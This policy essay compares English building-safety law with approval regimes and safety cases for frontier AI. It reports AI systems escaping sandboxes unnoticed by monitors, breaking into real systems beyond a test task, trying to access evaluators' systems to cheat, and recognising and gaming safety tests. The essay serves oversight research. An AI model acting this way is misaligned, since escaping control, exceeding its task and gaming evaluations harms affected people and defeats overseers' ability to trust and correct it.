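David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes regulation that an industry or its leading firms have shaped to their own advantage. *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), a conservative commentary in the Patriot Post, raises the same suspicion by questioning who would benefit most from the rules. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

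The charge has a plausible mechanism behind it. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the main cost of approval is the testing required beforehand, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one. They also suspect that approval works partly because the medicines industry has a manageable number of firms, though they admit this is unproven. A regulator might therefore find a concentrated industry convenient and do little to open it up.

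Anthropic can reply that it has made sacrifices too. Besides the 14-day wait, Parekh reports that it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. This is modest evidence of sincerity, since a leading company can withstand a short delay and might gain if the law then imposed the same delay on everyone else. The content of the proposals is better evidence. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect developers from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation mainly for its own protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

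The cost to newcomers depends largely on which models need approval. *Certified Safe* predicts that the scheme will cover few models because dangerous abilities require huge investments, and the leading models of 2024 cost more than $100 million to train. A company with that much to spend can probably afford an application. But as better methods make powerful models cheaper, the regulator would have to lower the threshold, and smaller firms would need approval too. Sacks's objection would then be stronger, and the regulator could answer it by providing standard tests and charging small applicants less.

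Developers could also capture the regulator quietly, through the requirements it sets. In the aircraft model, the regulator works out with each applicant what the applicant has to prove. The first few developers would probably influence the requirements that others later had to meet, and the regulator might come to depend on their expertise. The FAA delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. An AI regulator could reduce this danger by publishing its requirements for each model, except for details that would help an attacker, and by asking independent researchers and smaller companies to comment on them before the next developer applied.

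## Safety records, later changes and incident reports

An approval covers a building or a model as it was when the regulator examined it. Afterwards, builders swap materials, owners refurbish the building, and AI developers retrain their models and connect them to new tools. English building law therefore requires a permanent record of each higher-risk building, controls changes during construction, and makes firms report dangerous faults.

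### What the golden thread contains

Under *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023*, the client must keep the golden thread in an electronic store that the designers and builders can use. Before construction starts, the store must contain the fire statement from the planning stage, the plans and documents the BSR approved at gateway 2, and the evidence that the design complies with building regulations. The client then adds every change, every report of a dangerous fault and eventually the application for a completion certificate. The client must also keep old versions and record any change that the builders propose and then drop.

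The information must be accurate, secure and understandable to the people who need it, and the store must show who changed what and when. An engineer investigating a fault ten years later should be able to see the architect's original wall design, what replaced it and why.

On completion, the client gives the accountable person a copy of the record with its filing structure and indexes intact, so that they do not receive thousands of unsorted files. If the project is sold before completion, the outgoing client has 14 days to hand over the record. The new client then has 28 days to confirm to the BSR that they have received it, or explain why they cannot.

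*The Higher-Risk Buildings (Keeping and Provision of Information etc.) (England) Regulations 2024* (2024) govern the record once people have moved in. Each accountable person keeps the information for their part of the building, including plans, structural assessments, fire safety measures and evacuation arrangements. Anyone who gives up the role must pass the record to their successor, and failing to do so can be a crime, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Building Safety Act the golden thread of information*.

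The principal accountable person also sends the BSR a much shorter set of "key building information", which the regulator uses to study trends across buildings. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *BSA 2022* (2023) reports that the government made some of this information, such as the dates of past building work, optional because of the cost and because it often did not exist. The golden thread for many older towers will therefore be incomplete at first.

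### Who may see it

Accountable persons cannot withhold information from the BSR on grounds of security, commercial confidentiality or privacy, according to DLUHC's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Higher-Risk Buildings (Keeping and Provision of Information etc.)* (2024). The fire service automatically receives the safety case report and certain plans, and can ask for the rest. Flat owners and residents aged 16 or over receive basic safety information and can request more. Someone planning building work can get the fire and structural details of the part they intend to alter.

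Accountable persons may withhold some details from residents for security reasons. DLUHC's example is how much force the bollards outside a building can withstand. Accountable persons may also keep trade secrets from residents, contractors and each other, unless the information is significant for managing safety, so an outgoing owner could not withhold a worrying cladding survey from its successor as commercially sensitive.

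### Whether the industry can keep such a record

Before Parliament passed the Building Safety Act, Spinardi, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, warned in *Will the Hackitt Review recommendations be easily implemented?* that the golden thread would be hard to create. Spinardi explained that the previous handover rule required developers to declare that they had passed on fire safety information, but nobody checked what it contained or whether it had reached the right person.

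Spinardi expected three obstacles to the digital building models that Hackitt favoured. Most construction firms are small, and many would do the cheapest thing the law allowed. The industry had no settled data standard, so the firms on each project would have to agree on what to record and in what format. He worried most about competence, because a good record does not help a building manager who cannot interpret it.

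The law now addresses the handover problem by requiring the recipient to confirm that the information has arrived and is sufficient. It does much less to standardise the records. The client need only use consistent terms "as far as is reasonably practicable", and two towers can have records organised in completely different ways.

These arrangements will face their first full test when a new building reaches gateway 3, which the BSR expects in April 2027, according to Inside Housing. Leanne Beirne, an architect, told the magazine that gateway 3 should in theory be simple, because the regulator has already reviewed the design and the applicant only has to show it has logged everything. Another comment in the article was that it would be wrong to assume the sector knows what a good submission looks like.

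Experience with refurbishments supports the second view. Some of the gateway 3 applications that the Building Safety Regulator returned as invalid in autumn 2026 lacked compulsory safety documents. Teams building new towers start with a complete set of approved plans, but they will have to account for several years of changes.

### Changes during construction

Between gateways 2 and 3, builders can depart from the approved plans only through a procedure called change control. The procedure regulations divide changes into three classes.

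A major change needs the BSR's approval, and the BSR has six weeks to decide. Any change to the external wall, the structure, the height or the number of staircases is major, and so is a switch to a product with a worse fire rating. A notifiable change requires only a notice to the BSR, and the builders can start as soon as the client has sent it. Examples are a new layout inside a flat and a switch to a product with the same or a better fire rating. All other changes are recordable. The client must have them logged before the work starts but does not need to tell the BSR. If the approved documents specify a class of product, swapping one product for another within the same specification is recordable.

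The principal contractor keeps the log. Each entry must name the person who recorded the change and anyone who advised on it, give the reasons, and explain why the building will still comply with the regulations. At Grenfell, a log like this would have required someone to record who had checked the cladding panels.

The BSR can move a type of change into a stricter class for a particular project. Related changes can go into one application, but if the client later discovers that a major change requires another major or notifiable one, the second has to wait until the BSR has decided on the first. In summer 2026 the BSR had 181 live requests for major changes and had closed 112, according to the Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals rise in Gateway 2 approvals*. The median request for new buildings took seven weeks, which was one week over the limit but a much better record than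 at gateway 2.

Emergency repairs to existing buildings are an exception. If a repair is too urgent to wait for approval, the client can carry it out first, tell the BSR as soon as reasonably practicable and then apply for a certificate to regularise the work.

### Reporting dangerous faults

Builders must report a "safety occurrence" to the BSR even if nobody has been hurt. The term covers any structural or fire safety problem that, if not fixed, would probably put a significant number of people at risk of death or serious injury once the building was in use. This includes a dangerous drawing that has not yet been built from.

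Before construction starts, the principal designer and principal contractor must set up a system for designers, contractors and regular site visitors to report safety occurrences. They must also inspect the designs and the work themselves. When either learns of a safety occurrence, it must tell the BSR by the quickest practicable means and send a written report within 10 days.

Prosecutors generally cannot use the report as evidence against whoever made it, except in cases such as lying to the regulator. This protection makes sense because the BSR needs to hear about mistakes from the people who made them. A firm also has a defence if it reasonably believed that the other had already reported the problem. This spares the BSR duplicate reports, but leaves a little room for firms to stay silent on the assumption that somebody else is dealing with the problem.

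Accountable persons have a similar duty in occupied buildings, and the government guidance *Operating a mandatory occurrence reporting system* extends it to problems revealed by residents' complaints. A tenant's complaint about a crack in a wall might therefore lead to a report to the regulator.

### What AI developers record and report

AI developers usually publish a system card with a new frontier model, describing their safety tests, the results and the safeguards. System cards grew out of the shorter model cards that Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A system card resembles the file a builder submits at gateway 3, but the AI developer decides what to include, and the card describes the model only as it was at release.

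The European Union comes closer to a golden thread. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document them and report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how. A developer that signs the code sends the EU's AI Office a model report before putting the model on the market. It must update the report if it has reason to think that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance after further training, access to new tools or an increase in the computing power the model uses to answer. If the developer is making the change itself, it must update the report first. It normally updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

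California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report whenever they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Each company therefore decides for itself what counts as a major change, whereas the UK government wrote the list of major changes for buildings.

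New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It follows the Californian law closely but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| English buildings under construction | A fault likely to put many people at risk of death or serious injury | Quickest practicable notice, then a written report within 10 days | BSR |
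| EU code of practice | Serious harm, or a serious security breach such as theft of the model's weights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of incident | AI Office |
| California | Certain incidents that cause injury or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public authority in the 24-hour cases |
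| New York, from 2027 | Largely the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | State officials |

The deadlines for reporting AI incidents are not obviously too long, but the larger gap is in what developers have to report. Under the Californian definition, an escape that injures nobody, like the one at OpenAI in September 2026, has to be reported only if the model deceived its developer to get around the controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might not have to report a barrier that failed because of an ordinary engineering mistake, or a theft of model weights that had not yet led to anyone being hurt.

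The building test would not transfer perfectly either, because it depends on whether a fault would probably endanger many lives. An engineer can usually judge that for a missing fire barrier, but developers and regulators could argue for months about whether a model's brief escape from a sandbox meets the test. An AI law could avoid this dispute by listing failures that developers must always report, such as unauthorised internet access, disabled monitoring and stolen weights. It should probably also copy the protection against self-incrimination.

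### Safety cases that change with the evidence

Even a complete safety record can go unread. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024) proposed linking a safety case to measurements so that the people who wrote it learn when part of the argument is no longer supported. They adapted methods from self-driving cars and applied them to a sample safety case about cyber-attacks.

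Suppose a developer argues that criminals cannot get useful help from its model because a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests in testing. The developer attaches that figure to the claim and sets a minimum of 98%. If the filter blocks only 94% in next month's test, the system flags the claim and every conclusion that depends on it. Someone then has to repair the filter, revise the argument or withdraw the model.

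Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) developed a more quantitative version in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*. Their hypothetical developer hires experts to evade its safeguards and measures how much effort they need. It uses the result to model how many would-be attackers that effort would deter, and repeats the estimate while the system is in use. The developer can then see the estimated risk rise as people find better ways around the safeguards.

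Unlike change control for buildings, these methods would catch increases in danger that arise when a model's users discover abilities its developer missed. A building does not become more dangerous in this way. But the software tracks only the measurements its designers chose, so the safety case will not show a growing danger that they never thought to measure.

### Five changes to an approved model

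Suppose a regulator has approved a model for use by 5,000 vetted companies. The developer pretrained it with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Customers can run it for up to two hours per task, although the developer has tested it for eight hours. The model can search the web, and a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons.

The developer now wants to make five changes. No AI law appears to use the building regime's three classes of change, so the sorting below is an inference from the building rules.

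| Proposed change | Class | Why | What would change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on accounting, using 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Notifiable | It uses 2% of the original computing, and repeated tests find no new danger | Major if further training passed 10% in total or weakened the safeguards |
| A tool for running programs on customers' computers | Major | The model could do harm that the approved tests did not cover | Recordable if the developer only replaced one search engine with a similar one |
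| Three hours per task instead of two | Recordable | The developer has already tested eight hours | Major above eight hours |
| A filter that blocks fewer requests | Major | The approval relied on the stronger filter | Notifiable if the new filter blocked more |
| Access for 20,000 vetted companies | Notifiable | More customers go through the same checks | Major if anyone could sign up |

Weakening the filter is the easiest change to classify, because it is like choosing a product with a worse fire rating. The developer may have a good reason, such as complaints from vaccine researchers whose legitimate questions the filter blocks, but the regulator should hear that reason before the developer makes the change.

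How the regulator should treat the change to the running time depends on what the developer tested before approval. Building law treats a swap within an approved specification as recordable, and under the same principle a developer would benefit from testing beyond its immediate plans. However, the eight-hour tests took place before the model could run programs on customers' computers. Once it had that tool, even a three-hour limit would need new tests, so the regulator should consider the two changes together.

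Small changes need a running total, because without one the developer could retrain the model as heavily as it liked, a little at a time. Five rounds of training at 2% each would reach the 10% limit, and a sixth would exceed it.

A six-week wait for each major change would be a heavy burden on AI developers. A developer that proposed a major change every two weeks would have three under review at any time, and some might depend on others. Approving some changes in advance would reduce the burden. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration finalised in December 2024, the maker of an AI-based medical device can submit a plan of future changes, with the tests each must pass, and then make those changes without a new application. An AI developer could get advance approval for routine retraining in the same way, but hardly for a tool that did not yet exist.

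Safety fixes should follow the rule for emergency repairs. A developer that finds a hole in its filter should close it immediately and tell the regulator afterwards.

### Whether the buffers still suit the pace of 2026

The 10% limit comes from Buhl and colleagues, whose sketch of a safety case expires once later improvements use up either of two margins. One allows for further training with up to 10% of the computing used in pretraining. The other allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks.

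Better training methods weaken this limit, as they do computing thresholds. At roughly the pace that *Certified Safe* describes, the real allowance would grow from 10% to 40% within a year of approval. Developers also now get more of their improvements from training after pretraining, so 10% looks generous.

The amount of computing used in training is an even worse guide to whether it has damaged a model's safeguards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10 training examples, for less than 20 cents. Training on that scale would never reach a 10% limit, so training that affects safeguards should count as major whatever its size.

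The one-year margin depends on a forecast, and even a reasonable forecast can quickly become out of date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of the tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A developer that planned for this rate would leave room for tasks 3.3 times as long after a year. If the length actually doubled every four months, that margin would last about seven months. This comparison overstates the problem, because the trend includes the release of better models and the margin covers only improvements to an existing one.

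So neither buffer is safe as the only trigger for a new safety case in 2026. The 10% limit could remain as a cap on further training. The developer could also repeat its tests for dangerous abilities every three months instead of waiting a year, using the best tools available at the time. It could then write a new safety case as soon as the results exceeded the level it had allowed for.

### Can a record explain a model?

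An engineer can work out from drawings how a tower will carry its weight and where smoke will go, but nobody can read a model's parameters in this way. One could therefore object that a golden thread for AI would preserve the parameters and test results without showing why the model behaves as it does.

The objection is right about prediction. A regulator could not approve a new use of a model from its record alone, and would have to ask for fresh tests. Spinardi's concern about competence is also more serious for AI, since even the best specialists can explain only parts of what happens inside a large model.

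But the objection overstates how much drawings explain. The plans for Grenfell's refurbishment could identify the cladding panels, but engineers needed fire tests to know how the panels would burn. Much of the golden thread consists of such test evidence and a record of who changed what and why. A record of changes would be useful for AI even if nobody understood how the model worked. If a chatbot began giving dangerous advice, investigators could check whether the problem started with the last round of training, a new tool or a change to the filter.

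AI records also have an advantage over building records in that investigators can rerun an old version of a model and give it tests that did not exist when the developer released it. For this to work, the developer would have to save the weights along with the instructions, tools, filters and settings the model used, because the same weights can behave very differently without them.

A developer could cheaply store every version of a model that went through a major change, since a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Keeping the copies secure would be harder, because each one is another target for thieves. A regulator could reduce this risk by leaving the weights with the developer and insisting on the right to run its own tests on them.

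## What a safety case must prove

Under the *Building Safety Act 2022*, the safety case for an occupied tower covers the spread of fire and structural failure, and ministers can add other dangers by regulation. A safety case for a frontier model has no agreed list of dangers to cover and no agreed level of acceptable risk.

### A tower's case and a model's case

The accountable person must take all reasonable steps, including steps to make an incident less serious if prevention fails. According to *Managing safety risks in high-rise residential buildings*, a reasonable step is proportionate to the risk and takes account of cost and practicality. The law sets no maximum probability for a fatal fire.

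The regulator's *Safety case toolkit* (2024) applies this to particular parts of a building. A bin chute, for example, passes through the fire barriers between floors, so the accountable person would have to explain what stops a fire in the bin store from spreading up the chute. *Safety case reports* takes the same approach to damage to the materials that protect a building's structure from fire. The accountable person has to show that they have taken all reasonable steps to stop such damage, whether deliberate or from wear and tear, from leading to a disaster.

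Buhl and colleagues divide an AI safety case into the four parts in the table. The entries for towers are inferences from the building rules.

| Part of the case | Occupied tower | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One building as it stands, used mainly as homes | One model with its safeguards, often open to anyone for almost any purpose |
| Objective | All reasonable steps against two dangers | A level of risk that a regulator or the developer has to choose |
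| Argument | Barriers and good management contain fire and keep the structure sound | The model lacks a dangerous ability, safeguards hold, or the model will not misuse its ability |
| Evidence | Surveys, inspection records and fire tests | Tests of the model, forecasts, expert opinion and records of company procedures |

A developer that offers a chatbot to anyone with a free account cannot examine every use separately. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers of more capable models may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead. The scope also has to include the developer's assumptions, such as that nobody will get around a certain safeguard. A reviewer should repeat some of the tests and ask whether those assumptions are reasonable.

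### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

Suppose a developer has to show that its model will not help anyone black out a country's power grid.

A developer could argue that its model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, as in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case. They expected developers to rely on this "inability" argument in early safety cases, because suitable tests already existed, and to outgrow it as models improved. That has started to happen. OpenAI could hardly use the argument for Astra's cyber skills after giving the model its highest risk rating in September 2026.

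The developer could accept that the model has the skills and argue that safeguards would stop an attack. It would then have to show that its filters, access limits and monitoring work against a determined opponent, whether a user or the model itself. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. Testers had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, running without its usual safeguards, escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps.

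The developer's last option is to argue that the model reliably will not cause a blackout, although it could and might have the opportunity. This "trustworthiness" argument is the hardest to support, because a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere, and developers do not understand how models work internally well enough to check. Buhl and colleagues also mention cases that rely on other AI systems' assessments of the model, but those systems would then need safety cases too.

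Developers therefore have to rely on less established arguments just as their models become more dangerous.

### What a transfer would require

Most proposals for AI safety cases start from the fact that other dangerous industries already use them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that this precedent justifies safety cases for AI only if developers also adopt those industries' methods.

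A safety case could serve as the test at an AI approval point if someone could list the hazards, the regulator had an agreed standard, tests predicted how the model behaves in use, and reviewers could tell a good case from a bad one. For towers, the first three conditions are roughly met. On the fourth, the BSR refused 77% of early applications for building assessment certificates, which suggests that its assessors can at least recognise poor safety management.

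### Listing the hazards

In 2019, researchers working for the regulators preparing the new regime drew up a preliminary list of serious incidents in tall residential buildings. According to HSE's *High Rise Residential Buildings*, they reviewed past incidents, studied how regulators handle major accidents on railways and at industrial sites, and held workshops with people from the sector. They also used "bow tie" diagrams, which place an event, such as a fire spreading out of a flat, between its causes and its consequences. Analysts then mark the barriers that could interrupt each path from cause to consequence.

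One could object that a frontier model has too many uses for anyone to do this. Buhl and colleagues agree that assessing every scenario individually is practically impossible.

But a regulator only needs to list the dangers that could harm very large numbers of people, and there are fewer of those. The EU's code of practice already names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. A law could adopt a list like this and let ministers add to it, as the Building Safety Act does.

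Grenfell shows why a list of dangers isn't enough. Everyone involved in the refurbishment knew that fire can spread through a building, but they missed a particular route, up the outside through the cladding. Engineers have since studied that route thoroughly. An AI model with a new ability, however, may cause a disaster in a way nobody has thought of. A regulator could reasonably demand a safety case for each danger on its list, but should not assume that an accepted case covers every way that danger could arise.

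### Agreeing how safe is safe enough

Buhl and colleagues describe how other industries divide risk into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable, those in the middle must be as low as is reasonably practicable, and those in the bottom need no further work. English law applies a standard like the middle band's to every occupied tower.

An AI law could copy the duty to take all reasonable steps, which would avoid an argument about numerical risk limits, but what counts as "reasonable" depends on what people know how to do. Fire doors, alarms and a sound structure leave a tower's residents with little risk, so a landlord who has taken every reasonable step has usually made the building safe. An AI developer might meet the same standard by taking every step known to researchers and still leave a 1% chance of catastrophe each year.

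The law would therefore also need a maximum level of risk that developers could not exceed, however much effort they had put into reducing it. The EU's code leaves each developer to define and justify the level of risk it will accept. Buhl and colleagues expect that regulators will typically set the limit, and give the example of a less than one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

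Other standards are easier to apply. Makers of self-driving cars often have to show that their car is at least as safe as a human driver, and an AI regulator could require that a new model add no risk beyond that of models already in use. This works only if the existing models are safe enough. A regulator could also set limits on a model's abilities, which it can test, instead of on deaths. The developer would then have to explain why a model below those limits is unlikely to kill anyone.

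### Thirty million years without a disaster

Observation alone could not show that a model meets Buhl and colleagues' example of a limit. If the chance of a disaster is one in ten million a year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − 10<sup>−7</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the true risk is lower than the limit, a statistician needs *n* to be large enough to bring this figure down to 5%:

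*n* = ln 20 ÷ 10<sup>−7</sup> ≈ 3.0 × 10,000,000 = 30 million years

The years here are system-years, so ten models in use for ten years provide 100. If none of the ten caused a disaster, the statistician could say with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 3% a year for each model, which is 300,000 times the limit. A decade without an AI catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the models met the standard.

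Towers provide more experience, though still not enough. If England's 13,000 or so higher-risk buildings went ten years without another fire like Grenfell, the record would support a claim that the yearly risk per building is below about one in 43,000. The regulator does not depend on such records, because engineers can break the problem into parts and test each one. They can time how long a fire door lasts in a furnace, and they understand why it lasts, so they can judge what will happen in a building they have never seen burn.

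A developer could divide its problem in a similar way. Suppose it expects one serious attempt a year to use its model for a biological attack. Its filter lets through one attempt in 1,000, its monitoring misses one in 100 of those, and the checks that DNA suppliers run on their customers miss one in 100 of those that remain. Multiplying these rates gives a risk of one in ten million a year. The developer could support the filter's figure with 3,000 realistic trials and no failures, and each of the other two with 300, instead of observing the whole system for 30 million years. It would need somewhat more trials in practice, because three claims that are each 95% certain are less certain together.

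This only works if the safeguards fail independently, and they may not. An attacker who can get past the filter is probably better than most at avoiding the monitoring. If half of those who beat the filter also beat the monitoring, the risk would be 50 times the limit, even though each safeguard had passed its own trials. The developer would have to test the safeguards together against skilled attackers.

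A safety case has to fill the rest of the gap with an understanding of why the safeguards work and expert judgement about what the tests leave out. Engineers have plenty of both for fire doors. Experts on frontier models disagree about how much the existing tests prove, so a reviewer should treat a figure like one in ten million mainly as a way to expose the developer's assumptions.

### Tests that a model recognises

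Trials are also useful only if the model behaves in them as it would in real use. A fire door burns the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but a model may act differently if it recognises a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways this can mislead testers. A model can deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, which weakens an inability argument, or it can seem safer and more cooperative than it is, which weakens a trustworthiness argument.

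*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that models could often tell tests from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In June 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The research covered models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

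In December 2026, AISI reported that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. The technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. Marie Buhl, lead author of the 2024 paper on safety cases, co-wrote the report.

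A model may suspect a test and still behave as it would otherwise, so the 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour. Anthropic's own analysis comes closer to that question. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of its behaviour, and a second AI system scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the second system linked awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

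A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one very artificial task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

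A passed test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and has a test that safe models always pass and dangerous ones fail 90% of the time. A pass would lower its estimate to about 1%. Now suppose a dangerous model recognises the test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. A pass would lower the estimate only to 9.7%. This second example assumes the worst case, but a regulator cannot rule it out without knowing how awareness affects a model's behaviour.

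Bad behaviour in a test remains informative. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve hidden data from a simulated computer network, with internet access switched on. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test and found that the model often reasoned that everyone involved was simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

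Test scores can also overstate a model's abilities, because models sometimes cheat. In one test, which a set-up error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds, since its monitor may miss some cases.

Manufacturers rigged fire tests of products used at Grenfell. Building regulators can check for this by buying a panel and burning it themselves. An AI regulator that repeats a developer's test may get the same misleading result, because the model can recognise the test and change its behaviour. The regulator could instead require the developer to run each important test with and without signs that it is a test, and to report the difference. A small difference would be reassuring but not conclusive. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, expects more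 capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

### Telling a good case from a persuasive one

Several critics, including the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson, think safety cases create false confidence because good ones are hard to write and review. Leveson worries most that people who set out to prove a system safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't.

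In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire, largely because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. An independent adviser had signed off the work without reading the reports.

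Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, partly because serious accidents are rare. People who work with safety cases mostly consider them effective, but they have an obvious interest in thinking so. A better argument for safety cases is that writing one gives critics specific claims to challenge and makes a gap like the one in Grenfell's fire strategy easier to notice.

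Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think AI researchers have adopted the name without enough of the method. In established industries, engineers start the case at the beginning of a project and use it to guide their decisions until the system goes out of service. AI researchers have mostly written theirs to justify releasing a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. An AI developer could similarly record why it left dangerous biology papers out of the training data. Feakins and colleagues fear that a case without such decisions behind it can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms what the company had already decided.

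In one sample safety case, the claim that a model posed no risk of new kinds of cyber-attack had a gap in its reasoning because it rested directly on test results, with no argument to connect the two. A reviewer would need to know why someone who failed to get help from the model during the test would also fail with more time or better tools.

Some of the same criticism applies to the building regime, because the safety case report comes only after residents have moved in. Gateway 2 makes up for this, because designers must justify their choices before construction. If an AI law required a safety case just before release and had no earlier approval point, developers would be likely to produce the kind of case that Feakins and colleagues criticise.

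Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could learn good practices from safety cases and turn them into fixed rules for later models of similar ability. Feakins and colleagues think a similar proposal by other researchers would sacrifice the flexibility that makes safety cases useful. The building regime shows that a regulator can use both fixed rules and safety cases. The building regulator checks fixed requirements at the gateways and considers a broader case later, so fixed rules would be a mistake mainly if they replaced the case altogether.

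Other critics think safety engineering is the wrong model for AI. Engineers who certify aircraft manage thousands of parts, each of which they understand, whereas a frontier model is a single part that nobody understands well. The danger comes from people or models that may be trying to defeat the safeguards, and industries that face deliberate opponents do not usually rely on safety cases. Feakins and colleagues themselves note that safety and security have traditionally been separate fields with important differences.

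The objection is a good reason to distrust failure rates from ordinary use, because an attacker will look for the rare input that makes the model fail. It is a weaker reason to stop requiring developers to explain themselves. A developer can still set out which attacks it considered, who tried them and how far they got. If it cannot make a convincing case for a very capable model, the regulator has learned something important about the model. Finding out why a policy that succeeded in another field would not work for AI is also informative. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and concluded that comparisons between fields can be useful even when they fail.

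### Who should judge the case

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

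Preparing for outside scrutiny can reveal problems that a developer has missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during cyber tests and broken into real systems, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent group that tests AI models, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

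But an auditor hired by the developer has the same reason to be lenient as the inspectors whom builders of tall blocks could once choose. The auditor is also likely to see only what the developer chooses to show. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test specific claims about its monitoring, for example that it covers every internal use of a model and would catch a model acting without permission. This would solve much of the access problem, but the evaluators would still need the developer's permission to be there.

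A public regulator would not depend on the developer for its next contract, and it could reject a case. But it would have other weaknesses. Buhl and colleagues point out that judging a safety case is more subjective than checking compliance with a rule, which leaves more room for favours to industry. A regulator that lets developers propose their own safety methods may also never gain the expertise to question those methods. Politicians could press it to accept a doubtful case because a rival country was about to release a similar model, and a standard as vague as "safe enough" would make that pressure hard to resist.

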